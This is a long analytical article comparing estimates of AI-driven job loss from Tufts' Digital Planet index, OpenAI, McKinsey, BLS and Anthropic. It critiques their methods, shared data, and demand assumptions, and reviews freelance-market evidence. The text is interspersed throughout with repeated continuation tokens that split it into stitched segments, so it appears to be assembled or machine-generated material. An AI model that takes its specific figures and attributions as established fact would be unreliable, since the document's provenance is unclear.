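For claims visitors, who have a rating of 3.2, the projected loss would be reduced to two-thirds of its original size, or 30 percent of jobs. With the corrected scale, it would be reduced to one-third, or 15 percent. The mistake may be only in the write-up and not affect the results. But if the researchers did divide by 5, the index overstates losses in many jobs that are partly physical.

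### What the index projects

| Scenario | Jobs lost | Share of the 151 million jobs analysed | Annual income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 2.7 million | 2% | $200 billion |
| Median | 9.3 million | 6% | $757 billion |
| Fast adoption | 19.5 million | 13% | $1.5 trillion |

Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, pairs the 9.3 million jobs with the $200 billion, but these figures come from different scenarios. Together they would mean that the lost jobs paid about $21,500 a year on average, whereas the median scenario implies about $81,000. Even when both figures come from the same scenario, the dollar figure needs care because Digital Planet counts a full year's median pay for every lost job, including those whose holders quickly find another.

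Projected job losses are highest for writers and authors, at 57 percent, followed by computer programmers and web and digital interface designers, both at 55 percent. Search Engine Journal's *New AI Jobs Index Ranks 784 Occupations By Loss Risk* also gives 54 percent for editors, 46 percent for web developers, 37 percent for public relations specialists and 35 percent for journalists. Projected losses are below 1 percent for roofers, orderlies and dishwashers.

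WrittenlyHub's *Tufts University Study Shows Content Professionals Among Most at Risk from AI* includes a chart of displacement risk that puts historians at 67 percent, above writers at 57. However, the 67 percent is the share of historians' tasks that AI is expected to automate, as The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* explains, while the 57 percent is the projected share of writers' jobs lost. No occupation ranks above writers in Tufts' projection of job losses, so the figure for historians must be lower than 67 percent.

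The index also lists 33 "tipping point" occupations, with 4.9 million workers, whose projected losses range from under 10 percent to over 40 percent depending on how quickly adoption speeds up. These swings partly reflect the shape of the curve. If an occupation's tasks all start equally automated, with no change in expertise and no reduction for physical work, moving it 2 units further along the curve raises its projected loss from 10 to 40 percent. The list helps identify the least stable projections, but it doesn't show that these occupations have a real threshold beyond which jobs suddenly disappear.

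The index also covers 530 metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, has the highest projected loss, at 9.9 percent of jobs. Digital Planet applies the same loss rate to an occupation everywhere, so projected losses vary between areas only because their mix of occupations varies. The index doesn't account for whether employers in San Jose adopt AI faster than employers elsewhere.

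### Settings that Tufts chose

Digital Planet states that the 25 percent starting point and the 5-unit move are assumptions. The usage records can't supply the starting point because they show how often people ask a chatbot to do something, but not how much of that work AI has replaced across the economy.

The assumed starting point affects the projection most for lightly automated tasks. If AI had automated only 10 percent of the most affected tasks, a task now estimated to be 1 percent automated would start at 0.4 percent and reach 37 percent instead of 60 percent. If AI had automated 50 percent of the most affected tasks, the same task would start at 2 percent and reach 75 percent. The most affected tasks would end above 90 percent in every case.

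The setting can be checked against employment data. By Tufts' formula, an occupation made up entirely of tasks that are 25 percent automated should already have about 28 percent fewer jobs than it otherwise would, unless employers are slow to respond. Few occupations are that uniform, but the same calculation with today's automation levels would give a predicted loss for each occupation to compare with the data. Digital Planet does not report having made this comparison.

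The distance along the curve makes an even larger difference:

| Automated today | After 3 units | After 5 units | After 7 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 52% |
| 1% | 17% | 60% | 92% |
| 10% | 69% | 94% | 99% |
| 25% | 87% | 98% | Over 99% |

It can also change the ranking of occupations. Suppose a few tasks make up 30 percent of one occupation's work, and AI has automated 25 percent of each of those tasks and none of the others. In a second occupation, AI has automated 1 percent of every task. After 3 units, the first occupation has lost 26 percent of its work and the second 17 percent. After 5 units, the first has lost 29 percent and the second 60 percent. A reader who distrusts the total of 9.3 million therefore can't just rely on the ranking instead.

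A task with no recorded AI use has odds of zero, which stay at zero when multiplied by 148. The model therefore treats such tasks as permanently safe, and any task with recorded use, however little, as moving toward full automation. New AI products could quickly make the first assumption wrong. The second does not account for tasks that AI may only ever do in part, for instance because a client wants to discuss a draft with the person who wrote it.

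Digital Planet says there is no predefined conversion between the curve's units and years, yet the headline projection covers two to five years. The odds of automation rise 2.7-fold each year if 5 units take five years, and about 12-fold each year if they take two. Anthropic has published several editions of its usage data, so researchers could at least estimate how fast recorded use has been growing and set the number of units accordingly.

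### Whether past patterns carry over

The coefficients from Autor and Thompson are supported by evidence, but Tufts applies them to much larger changes than those they describe. The charts of the fitted relationship show task changes of up to about 8 percent per decade in either direction. File clerks lost 13 percent of their tasks over four decades, a period in which computers changed their work a great deal. Tufts projects that historians will lose 67 percent in a few years. A pattern that holds for small, slow changes may not hold for one that large and fast, so the projected job losses could be too low or too high. Workers would have less time to adjust, but employers might also redesign the job around the remaining tasks.

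The estimates are imprecise even within the historical data. The coefficient on tasks has a standard error of 0.485, so its 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.35 to 2.25. With expertise unchanged and no reduction for physical work, the projected loss for claims visitors could be from 17 to 71 percent.

The choice among the paper's regressions matters much less, since the main alternatives would raise the central estimate for claims visitors only from 51 to about 54 percent. Digital Planet picked its regression for being the only one in which both effects are statistically significant at the 1 percent level. That is a poor reason, because a significant coefficient isn't necessarily more accurate. The chosen regression also leaves out four occupations that shrank dramatically, including telephone operators, though these four may be the closest precedents for jobs in which AI takes over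 nearly all the work.

A more serious problem is that Autor and Thompson measure each occupation's employment relative to the average for the economy. If one occupation shrinks by 20 percent relative to another, it may have lost a fifth of its jobs while the other stayed the same size, or it may have kept all its jobs while the other grew by 25 percent. The coefficients would be the same in both cases, but only in the first are jobs lost overall. Digital Planet treats every relative decline as an absolute one and adds them up to get 9.3 million. The regression supports the claim that occupations losing more tasks will do worse than others, but it can't establish how many jobs the country will lose.

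The two teams also use the same names for different measures. Autor and Thompson infer expertise from how rare and specialised the words in a task description are, whereas Tufts infers it from the level of preparation that O*NET lists for occupations with similar tasks. Autor and Thompson count tasks removed from or added to an occupation's official description, whereas Tufts counts how often people will still do each task. There is no strong reason to expect Autor and Thompson's coefficients to fit Tufts' measures.

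Finally, the formula does not account for differences in demand. A software developer and a data entry keyer who lose the same share of tasks, with the same change in expertise, get the same projected loss before the adjustment for physical work. OpenAI's framework would treat them differently because it considers demand for software much more elastic. The formula in effect assumes that every occupation will respond as the average one did between 1980 and 2018.

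### New jobs and the range of scenarios

Digital Planet deliberately left new jobs out of its projection. It argues that the evidence on them is too thin, since well-known projections such as the World Economic Forum's rely largely on employer surveys, and it plans to add them when better data exist. This is defensible for an estimate of gross losses, because a retraining programme has to help displaced workers even if other people find new jobs.

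The choice also leaves out new tasks within existing jobs, which the underlying regression could include. If AI gave claims visitors new tasks equal to 10 percent of their old total, the formula would put their job loss at 44 percent instead of 51, before accounting for any change in expertise.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told clients that AI is already speeding up the creation of new businesses. Angelo reports that Slok compares AI with cheap Chinese imports, which lowered costs for American manufacturers and helped raise the real value of their output by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024. The comparison gives more reason to expect higher output than higher employment, since many factory towns lost jobs over the same period. But it does show that a measure of job losses alone can leave out large gains in output.

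Digital Planet isn't consistent about this limit. In its first takeaway, it tells readers not to "buy the argument" that AI will simply help people move to higher-value work, but a model that excludes new work can't test that argument. The group also reports that each additional percentage point of automation brings 0.75 points of job loss. That ratio mostly follows from the coefficients and physical-work reductions that the researchers put into the model, so it is weak evidence about the labour market itself.

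The main defence of the projections is that they are scenarios, not a forecast. The fast scenario has more than seven times the job losses of the slow one, and Digital Planet acknowledges that licensing rules, unions and managers' decisions could affect the outcome. It also warns that losses may come slowly at first and then more sharply, because companies must replace old systems and retrain staff before AI changes how many people they need. This warning is sensible, but it makes a horizon of two to five years harder to justify.

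The range covers different speeds of adoption, but not the uncertainty in the regression or the possibility that relative declines are not absolute ones. Digital Planet points out that its median is close to Goldman Sachs' baseline estimate of 6 to 7 percent displacement. The agreement would be more convincing if the researchers had estimated how far AI will move along the curve instead of choosing the distance themselves. A somewhat shorter or longer distance would have produced a different total from the same data.

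## Which occupations all the measures flag

OpenAI puts 18 percent of US jobs at high automation risk, and McKinsey estimates that technology could automate 57 percent of work hours. Digital Planet projects the loss of 6 percent of jobs, and BLS rates 206 occupations as very highly exposed. Each figure counts something different, so the same occupation can add a lot to one and very little to another.

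For example, customer service representatives hold about 2.8 million jobs. If OpenAI places the occupation in its high-risk group, all 2.8 million count towards the 18 percent, even if employers cut only a few. BLS counts the occupation as one of its 206. McKinsey counts the hours that machines could do, which would equal the working time of about 2.2 million representatives if the occupation matches the 80 percent average for office and administrative support. Digital Planet counts only the jobs it expects to disappear, which would be about 170,000 if representatives lost jobs at the average rate.

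OpenAI's 18 percent and Digital Planet's 6 percent can therefore both be right. OpenAI's high-risk group contains about 27 million jobs, and Digital Planet projects a loss of 9.3 million. Even if all of those losses fell in the high-risk group, about two-thirds of its jobs would remain.

The measures also differ in time frame. Digital Planet's projection covers two to five years, while McKinsey's 57 percent and the BLS categories aren't tied to any date.

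Occupations are easier to compare, because all five organisations use the government's classification or O*NET's more detailed version of it.

### Occupation by occupation

OpenAI and McKinsey name only some of the occupations in their groups, and the table marks the rest "not published". "Chart only" marks occupations that Richmond plots on a chart without naming their group in the text. BLS, Anthropic and Digital Planet rate nearly every occupation, but the table gives only the results that they or press reports have highlighted. A dash means only that the occupation's result was not highlighted.

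| Occupation | OpenAI | McKinsey | BLS, Anthropic and Tufts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | High automation risk | About 80% of hours automatable (all office support) | Anthropic: 67% observed exposure |
| Customer service representatives | Chart only | About 80% of hours automatable (all office support) | BLS: very high; Anthropic: 70% observed exposure |
| Bookkeeping clerks | High automation risk (some roles) | About 80% of hours automatable (all office support) | – |
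| Computer programmers | Not published | Not published | Anthropic: 75% observed exposure; Tufts: 55% of jobs lost |
| Software developers | Reorganize | Agent-centric | BLS: very high; Tufts: exposure score 89.5 |
| Writers and authors | Not published | Not published | Tufts: 57% of jobs lost |
| Lawyers | Reorganize | Agent-centric | – |
| Court reporters | Not published | Not published | Tufts: exposure score 96.4 |
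| Registered nurses | Not published | People-centric | – |
| Cashiers | Chart only | Not published | – |
| Truck drivers | Chart only | Not published | Tufts: projected loss reduced for physical work |
| Electricians | Less immediate change | Not published | – |
| Firefighters | Not published | People-centric | BLS: low |
| Dishwashers | Less immediate change (many food-service jobs) | Not published | Anthropic: 0%; Tufts: under 1% of jobs lost |

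Data entry keyers rank near the top most consistently. Four of the five organisations have results for software developers, and they agree that AI can do much of the work, but OpenAI expects employers to keep needing people for it, as it does for lawyers. Cashiers and truck drivers are harder to rank. McKinsey expects some of the largest job losses in retail and transportation, while Digital Planet scales down its projections for jobs that involve driving.

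Court reporters are the clearest example of a high-scoring occupation that may not lose jobs. Their Tufts exposure score is the seventh highest of any occupation, but certification laws still protect most of them.

### Customer service representatives under each measure

OpenAI's strict version of human necessity ignores callers' preference for a human agent, so demand determines which group customer service representatives belong to. The occupation could grow with AI if cheaper service led companies to offer much more of it, and some might well add phone support or longer hours. But high automation risk seems likelier, because customers mostly call when something has gone wrong, and they won't have more problems just because calls cost less to answer.

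If Richmond counted the preference for human agents, the same occupation would probably move to the reorganize group. The occupation makes up about 1.9 percent of the jobs in the framework, so if OpenAI does count it as high-risk, this one decision about definitions accounts for almost two of the 18 percentage points.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts customer service representatives in its highest exposure category. It also projects that the occupation, which has 2.8 million jobs, will lose 5 percent of them, or 141,800, by 2035. That is about 14,000 jobs a year. TechInformed reports that the agency attributes the fall to advances in AI and in speech and language processing, which will let computers handle more interactions. The agency did not become more pessimistic about customer service after a year of rapid progress in AI. Its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, had a slightly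 larger fall of 5.5 percent, or 153,700 jobs.

In a presentation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected generative AI to reduce employment in several business and office administration occupations. The presentation also describes how BLS used exposure scores to choose where to look for AI effects, so the projection is not independent confirmation of the exposure measures.

Anthropic gives the occupation a score of 70.1 percent, its second highest. A score that high is possible only if automated use covers at least 40 percent of the occupation's tasks, weighted by time. The main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, which is better evidence of workplace automation than a person asking a chatbot for advice, but it doesn't show how many call centres have automated them.

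McKinsey gives no figure for customer service jobs specifically, but it expects the largest job losses in office and administrative support, which includes them. Answering routine enquiries is also the kind of work in which it expects machines to replace people.

The Tufts measure gives the least clear result of the five for customer service representatives. They are not in Digital Planet's summary of the most vulnerable jobs or among the 20 occupations with the highest exposure scores. Part of the reason may be that the job-loss projection measures AI use relative to how often US workers do each activity. If chatbot users ask for help equally often with two activities, but workers do one 100 times as often as the other, the rarer activity gets a relative score 100 times as high. The 2.8 million customer service representatives answer questions all day, so even heavy AI use could be small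 relative to the amount of work they do.

The Claude records may also differ from the ones behind Anthropic's score. Digital Planet counts interactions from the United States, and its methodology does not mention API traffic, where Anthropic finds much of the customer service work. If that traffic is missing, the index could rank the occupation much lower than Anthropic does, even though both use Anthropic's data.

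### Where the results agree

Routine clerical and information-handling work scores high on almost every measure. Anthropic averaged the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues across office and administrative occupations and found that a language model could in theory speed up 90 percent of the work. Much of this work converts text from one standard form to another, and people can check the result quickly. Such tasks count as exposed under almost any definition, whether researchers measure time saved, actual chatbot use or the skills a machine would need.

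BLS also expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, the largest decline of any major occupational group. Not all of this projected decline is evidence of AI's effects. TechInformed reports that BLS projects a 26 percent fall in data entry jobs and attributes it to a mix of AI, machine learning, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text. BLS attributes the decline in telephone and switchboard operators to automated phone systems.

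The Tufts exposure score agrees less with the other measures about which occupations are most exposed. Digital Planet's 20 most exposed occupations include neither data entry keyers nor customer service representatives, and 11 of them are computing jobs, such as web developers, database architects and data scientists. Most of the list is still information work, but mainly professional rather than routine office work.

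Hands-on trades and personal care are at the other end. OpenAI puts electricians in its group with less immediate change, and BLS puts dental hygienists in its lowest category. On Digital Planet's 100-point exposure scale, nursing assistants score 18.2, massage therapists 12.3 and orderlies 4.2. Nordqvist explains the pattern using plumbing, where software can suggest the cause of a leak, prepare a quote and book the visit, but can't reach a damaged pipe in a confined space and repair it safely.

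The agreement at the bottom of the ranking also has a mechanical cause. Under the scoring rule of Eloundou and colleagues, a manual task scores 0 no matter how researchers count tasks that need extra software. The way they count those tasks mostly affects occupations in the middle and upper part of the ranking.

McKinsey's measure is the exception because it includes robots. Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers score only 13.6 for exposure in the Tufts index, but McKinsey places welders in its robot-centric group, where machines could do most of the work. The low scores on the other measures therefore indicate only that language models can do little of this work, not that the jobs are safe from automation.

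### How much of the evidence is shared

Several of the measures use the same ratings or records, so when those measures flag the same occupation, their results are not independent confirmation.

| Measure | 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues | Records of Claude use | Records of Copilot use | Other main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's groups | Yes | No | No | ChatGPT records; language-model estimates of human necessity and demand |
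| BLS categories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two other sets of theoretical scores |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | Yes | Yes | No | Estimates of time spent on each task |
| Tufts exposure score | Yes | No | No | Two other sets of ratings |
| Tufts job losses | No | Yes | Yes | Historical links between tasks and employment |
| McKinsey's work hours | No | No | No | Its own scores for about 2,000 activities |

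OpenAI's framework relies most on the 2023 ratings because they are its only source for theoretical exposure. Three of the five BLS sources also depend on the ratings or their scoring rule: the original study, the study by Eisfeldt and her co-authors, and Anthropic's measure.

The Tufts exposure score depends on the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues more than its published weights suggest. These ratings count for 46 percent of the score when an occupation has all three sets of scores, but when a set is missing, the researchers divide its weight among the others. Digital Planet has the 2023 ratings for 91 percent of occupations and Brynjolfsson's scores for only 70 percent, so at least 21 percent of occupations have the 2023 ratings but not Brynjolfsson's scores. For those occupations, the 2023 ratings count for 72 percent of the exposure score if Felten's scores are available, and for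 all of it if they are not.

McKinsey scores activities itself, so its agreement with the others is stronger evidence. But it isn't fully independent, because like the others it starts from O*NET's descriptions of occupations and judges activities one at a time. If O*NET leaves out something important about a job, or if the job's tasks can't really be separated, all five organisations can make the same mistake.

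### Why shared inputs weaken the agreement

Suppose that four measures are each wrong about one occupation in five. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong about only one occupation in 625 (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). If all four copied the same ratings, they would all be wrong about one occupation in five, and three of them would add no evidence. The real measures are somewhere between these extremes, because each combines the shared ratings with something else.

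How far a rating error spreads across the measures depends on whether the rating is too high or too low. Suppose the 2023 raters had given a 0 to training users, a software developer's task that AI can now do in some formats. OpenAI would leave the task out of the occupation's exposure, and Anthropic would give it no weight however often people used Claude for it. The same error would make the occupation's Tufts exposure score too low, along with its rank in at least two of the five BLS sources, so the four measures would agree because of one bad rating.

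Anthropic's usage data can correct ratings that are too high but not ratings that are too low. If the raters wrongly gave a task a score of 1, OpenAI and Tufts would count it, but Anthropic would count it only if people used Claude for it at work. Anthropic's agreement with the other measures is therefore stronger evidence when they rate an occupation as highly exposed than when they rate it as barely exposed.

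Usage data offer some support for the low scores, since tasks scored 0 made up only 3 percent of the Claude use that Anthropic examined. If the raters had missed a lot of work that AI could do, those tasks would probably have made up a larger share. This evidence is weaker for manual jobs, because the people who do them seldom use Claude.

Some of the agreement about computer programmers comes from counting the same evidence twice. Anthropic's score of 75 percent and Tufts' projected loss of 55 percent both draw on records from Claude, whose users do an unusual amount of coding. Tufts also uses Copilot records, but weights the two sources equally. Together, the two results are not much stronger evidence than either one alone. The older ratings are a better second source, and they also put programmers near the top.

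The evidence that data entry keyers are highly exposed is stronger because it is more varied. OpenAI's placement combines the 2023 ratings with judgements about human necessity and demand. Anthropic has records of people handing the occupation's main task to Claude, and McKinsey's high figure for office support comes from its own comparison of skills and technology. If the occupation actually had low exposure, all three would have to be wrong, for partly different reasons.

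### Published correlations

None of the five organisations appears to have published a correlation between its results and those of the other four. The closest figure is a correlation of 0.73 between two of their inputs, Microsoft's Copilot scores and the 2023 ratings. Shared ratings can't explain this agreement, because the Copilot scores come from recorded use and the 2023 ratings come from judgements about capability.

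A correlation of 0.73, however, could come almost entirely from the difference between desk jobs and manual jobs, with little agreement about which desk jobs are most exposed. If two rankings agreed on which half of all occupations is more exposed but ordered the occupations within each half at random, their ranks would still have a correlation of 0.75. Weak agreement about desk jobs would fit the Budget Lab at Yale's finding, reported by Nordqvist, that exposure measures disagree more about the most exposed occupations.

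OpenAI's groups should match exposure rankings less closely than the rankings match each other. The estimated response of demand partly determines an occupation's group, and Richmond reports minimal correlation between that estimate and theoretical exposure. If the demand estimates are accurate, they add useful information that exposure scores lack, but estimates that were mostly noise would produce the same low correlation.

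A survey offers a more independent check than another set of ratings or chatbot records. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers about their use of generative AI and linked the answers to detailed occupations and tasks. Exposure scores explained some of the variation in adoption across occupations, but far from all of it. In most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers use it. Two people in the same highly exposed job can therefore differ more in their use of AI than the occupation's score suggests.

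Bick and colleagues also found that measures built from chatbot records tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities shared by many occupations. If software labels a request to polish a cover letter as editing text, the conversation can raise the scores of editors, secretaries and lawyers, although none of them took part. The measures built from Claude and Copilot records could both contain this error, so their agreement about an office job may partly reflect how researchers sort conversations.

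## Whether heavy exposure means fewer jobs

OpenAI and Digital Planet agree that AI can do much of the work of software developers, lawyers and teachers, but they disagree about how this will affect the number of jobs. OpenAI expects many exposed professions to reorganize or grow, while Digital Planet warns that "the more AI helps you do your job, the more expendable you can become".

### The two arguments

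Both arguments begin with the same time saving. AI lets a worker finish tasks faster, so each unit of output takes less labour.

OpenAI then looks at customers, who may buy more if the work gets cheaper or better. If sales grow more than productivity, employers need more workers. Richmond calls this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If sales grow less than productivity, employment falls, but an occupation that needs a person doesn't disappear.

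Digital Planet looks at the employer, who has less reason to hire, especially at entry level, when existing staff work faster.

Suppose a company has ten developers who deliver ten software features a month, and AI makes each of them 25 percent more productive. If customers still want ten features, the company needs only eight developers. It needs all ten if customers want 12.5 features, and twelve if they want 15. Digital Planet is right that AI reduces the number of workers needed for a given level of sales. The two organisations differ on whether AI also raises sales, and by how much.

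Richmond also accepts that jobs may be lost where demand grows too little, so the direct conflict is mainly over the 12 percent of jobs that OpenAI says could grow with AI. Digital Planet's model can't identify those jobs because it treats demand the same way in every occupation.

Digital Planet supports its view with a strong correlation between the share of an occupation's tasks that AI augments and the occupation's projected job loss. Writers, editors and computer programmers are high on both. But both figures draw on records of Claude use. If people often bring an occupation's tasks to Claude, some conversations count as augmentation and others as automation, so the two figures tend to rise together. The job losses are also Digital Planet's own projections, so the correlation can't show that workers helped by AI later lost their jobs.

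The group also points to surveys in which business leaders say they plan to use AI to reduce hiring. Those plans are some evidence that hiring will fall, but in McKinsey's surveys, far fewer employers had cut staff than had expected to.

### Software developers

OpenAI's web article lists software developers among the occupations likely to reorganize, although Richmond's estimate of very elastic demand for their work points to growth. Both could be right if customers would buy much more software at lower prices, but software companies keep much of the savings as profit.

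Digital Planet ranks developers first for total income lost. It attributes this to their high salaries and large numbers, so the ranking is a poor guide to how likely a given developer is to lose a job. For example, a hypothetical occupation with two million workers, each paid $130,000, would lose $26 billion in income if 10 percent of its jobs disappeared. One with 100,000 workers, each paid $70,000, would lose less than $4 billion even if 55 percent of its jobs disappeared.

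Demand for software could plausibly be very elastic, but not all extra demand creates work for developers. A finished program costs almost nothing to copy, so a million new users may require hardly any more developers. New jobs have to come from new programs, new features or software made for a single customer. Richmond gives "software features" as an example of what an occupation produces, and features are a closer measure of developers' work than the number of copies sold.

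Even if customers want more features, they may not need a developer to make them. In July 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of more than 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users. Of the messages about occupation-specific tasks, 43.5 percent concerned an occupation other than the user's own. A marketer, for example, can fix a problem on a website without waiting for a developer. The figure shows that output can grow without a matching increase in specialist jobs. It doesn't measure lost work for specialists, because some of these users would otherwise have left the task undone.

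This weakens OpenAI's case for growth in other occupations too. If AI makes human tutors 20 percent cheaper, some families who can't afford one now will hire one, but others will use a chatbot that costs far less. OpenAI's argument therefore holds only if people want much more of the service when it gets cheaper and still want a person to provide it.

### The government's projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth in several computing occupations that score near the top of Digital Planet's exposure index. The projections in the table are from TechInformed.

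| Occupation | Tufts exposure score | Projected change in jobs, 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 96.9 | +35% |
| Computer and information research scientists | – | Nearly +22% |
| All computer and mathematical occupations | – | +7% |
| Web developers | 98.3 | Nearly +4% |
| All occupations | – | Close to +4% |

The agency projects that jobs for web developers, who are often used as an example of an exposed occupation that will grow anyway, will grow about as fast as the average for all occupations.

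The projection for data scientists is much stronger, but it doesn't directly support OpenAI's argument that customers buy more of an existing service when its price falls. The agency attributes the growth partly to demand for AI systems, which can create jobs without a fall in prices. For example, a bank may hire data scientists to build a fraud-detection system because such systems now work well, even if data scientists cost as much as before.

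These projections are hard to reconcile with the Tufts index, which projects that 46 percent of web developers' jobs will be lost within two to five years. If 100 web developers became 54, their number would then have to almost double to reach the 104 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for 2035. Both projections could be right, because the Tufts index leaves out new jobs and the Bureau estimates the net change. But a loss and recovery on that scale would be extraordinary, so at least one of them is probably far off.

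The government's figures can't show which, because they rest on BLS's assumption that productivity and technology will advance much as they have in the past. BLS reasons that employers and workers take time to work out how to use new technology, but it acknowledges that recent developments in AI have raised the prospect of faster progress. Faster progress could let companies manage with fewer web developers while increasing demand for people who build AI systems, so it would not necessarily make the projections for computing too high.

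### Court reporters, lawyers and teachers

Court reporters are highly exposed, but Richmond considers their employment strongly supported in the near term by laws that require a person to certify transcripts. These laws make the occupation unlikely to disappear soon, but they don't determine how many court reporters there will be.

Suppose a court reporter spends 20 hours a week at hearings and 20 hours preparing transcripts. If AI halves the preparation time, the same work takes 30 hours, and three reporters can do what four did. If the law also allowed courts to record hearings and have a reporter only check and certify the transcript, the work would take 10 hours, and one reporter could do the work of four. The job losses would depend on which parts of the work the law reserves for a person.

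Lower prices would probably not save many of those jobs. A cheaper transcript doesn't give people much more reason to go to court, although some might order copies they can't afford today.

Regulations also prevent AI from doing many parts of a lawyer's job. OpenAI expects AI to let each lawyer review more documents, while Digital Planet lists legal professionals among the groups next at risk. Both can be right if clients don't bring much more work.

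Demand for legal work probably responds to price differently across the profession. A company facing a lawsuit needs a defence whatever the price, and cheaper document review won't bring it more lawsuits. It may ask for a more thorough search or just take the lower bill. A household without a will might pay a lawyer for one if the price fell far enough. A firm that reviews documents for large companies could therefore shrink while a practice serving households grows, and a single elasticity for all lawyers would average the two markets.

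The household market is also where AI is most likely to compete directly with lawyers. One example OpenAI gives of people doing another occupation's work is a small-business owner who uses ChatGPT to review a contract. If such clients don't go to a lawyer even when fees fall, demand for legal help can grow without adding many legal jobs.

Richmond and Digital Planet both find pressure on teaching jobs. Richmond's elasticity estimates for teachers are low, which is plausible because pupil numbers and public budgets largely determine how much schooling a district provides. Digital Planet projects that educational services will lose 8.3 percent of their jobs, or about 1.1 million, with the risk concentrated in grading and administrative work. Many of those jobs are outside schoolteaching because the sector includes universities and office staff.

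Saving time on grading doesn't automatically reduce the number of teachers a school needs. Suppose 20 teachers each give 25 hours of lessons a week. If AI saves each teacher five hours of grading, the school still has to provide 500 hours of lessons. It could manage with 19 teachers by raising the teaching load to a little over 26 hours, or it could let teachers spend the extra time preparing individual materials. Digital Planet's argument works only if schools choose heavier teaching loads or larger classes. Union contracts and rules on class size may affect the number of teachers more than anything in either model.

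OpenAI and Digital Planet are also both concerned about junior staff. OpenAI asks whether reorganized professions will still have entry-level roles where people can learn. An experienced lawyer can check an AI-drafted contract partly because they spent years drafting contracts themselves. If firms hire fewer juniors, total employment may fall only slowly at first, but fewer people will later have the judgement that keeps the occupation in OpenAI's reorganize group.

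### Evidence from freelance work

Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look for early changes in demand, because clients who need less work done can post fewer projects without having to decide, as an employer would, whether to cut jobs.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of the freelance marketplace Upwork by two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to language models. Profiles, education, job history and client ratings became less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful.

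The study supports Digital Planet more than OpenAI, because total demand fell in the categories where AI should have made the work cheaper. OpenAI's argument depends on lower prices increasing the total amount of work. The greater importance of price doesn't show that this happened, because a client can choose the cheaper of two translators without buying more translation.

The decline seems largest for small and simple jobs. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's management told investors AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market. This fits the prediction that junior workers suffer first.

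AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline. According to figures Huxiu cites from the data firm Vollna, postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking and 20 percent in translation. If AI were the only cause, translation should probably have fallen more than IT and networking, because a client can get a usable translation from a chatbot more easily than a working network. A general slowdown or changes at Upwork may also have reduced postings.

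Other freelance work is growing quickly. Upwork had 90 percent more contracts for generative AI and creative production in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while average revenue per contract fell by 13 percent. These figures imply that total revenue from such contracts rose by about 65 percent.

Lower prices can't explain most of that increase. Explaining all of it would take an elasticity of almost 7 (90 divided by 13), nearly four times the highest value on Richmond's chart. More likely, many clients wanted a kind of work they had not bought before. Revenue per contract can also fall because projects are smaller, even if the price of the same project hasn't changed.

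Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) described a similar split in earlier Upwork data, with AI replacing simple, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related jobs. It also reported that companies were hesitant to hire full-time knowledge workers because of uncertainty about AI. Some of the growth in freelance AI work may therefore come from companies using freelancers instead of hiring employees.

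In November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published their own study, which found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main results on pay and hours:

| Measure | AI-related projects compared with others |
|---|---|
| Budget of fixed-price postings | About 52% higher |
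| Posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | About 41% more |

The comparisons are between projects in the same subcategory and month, so they don't simply reflect software projects costing more than translations. Hours differ much more than hourly rates, which suggests that AI-related projects involve more work rather than better-paid work. But the two results come from different samples of contracts, so they can't be multiplied to calculate a freelancer's earnings.

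The extra hours fit OpenAI's argument if clients respond to AI by asking for more ambitious projects. But a project to add an AI assistant to a company's website may be bigger than an ordinary website repair. The study measures associations and doesn't show what would have happened to the same project without AI.

Total hours depend on both the number of projects and their size. If hours per contract rise by 41 percent, a 29 percent fall in the number of contracts would cancel the gain. Only some projects are AI-related. If they made up one contract in ten and the rest were unchanged, the AI premium would raise average hours across all contracts by only about 4 percent.

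The freelance evidence favours Digital Planet's view for small, routine jobs and OpenAI's more optimistic view for AI-related projects, though the latter is mainly because clients are buying something new. It doesn't show that cheaper tutoring, financial advice or legal help has led clients to hire more people, which is what OpenAI's growth group depends on. Freelancers are also a small and unusual part of the workforce, and a company can drop a freelancer much more easily than a lawyer or teacher on its staff.

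### What data would settle the question

A good test would follow one service and record its price, the amount sold and the hours that specialists spend on it. Suppose, for example, that AI cuts a lawyer's time per will by 25 percent and lawyers lower their prices. If they sell 15 percent more wills, total hours fall by about 14 percent. If they sell one-third more, total hours stay the same, and if they sell 40 percent more, total hours rise by 5 percent.

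Researchers would also need to count the wills that people write with a chatbot instead of a lawyer. If the total number of wills doubled but lawyers wrote no more than before, demand would have grown as OpenAI expects, and the number of lawyers could still fall as Digital Planet expects.

The amount of code is a poor measure of software output, because AI can generate a lot of code that customers never use. It would be better to track the features customers pay for, the hours developers spend on them, and the number of features other employees build themselves.

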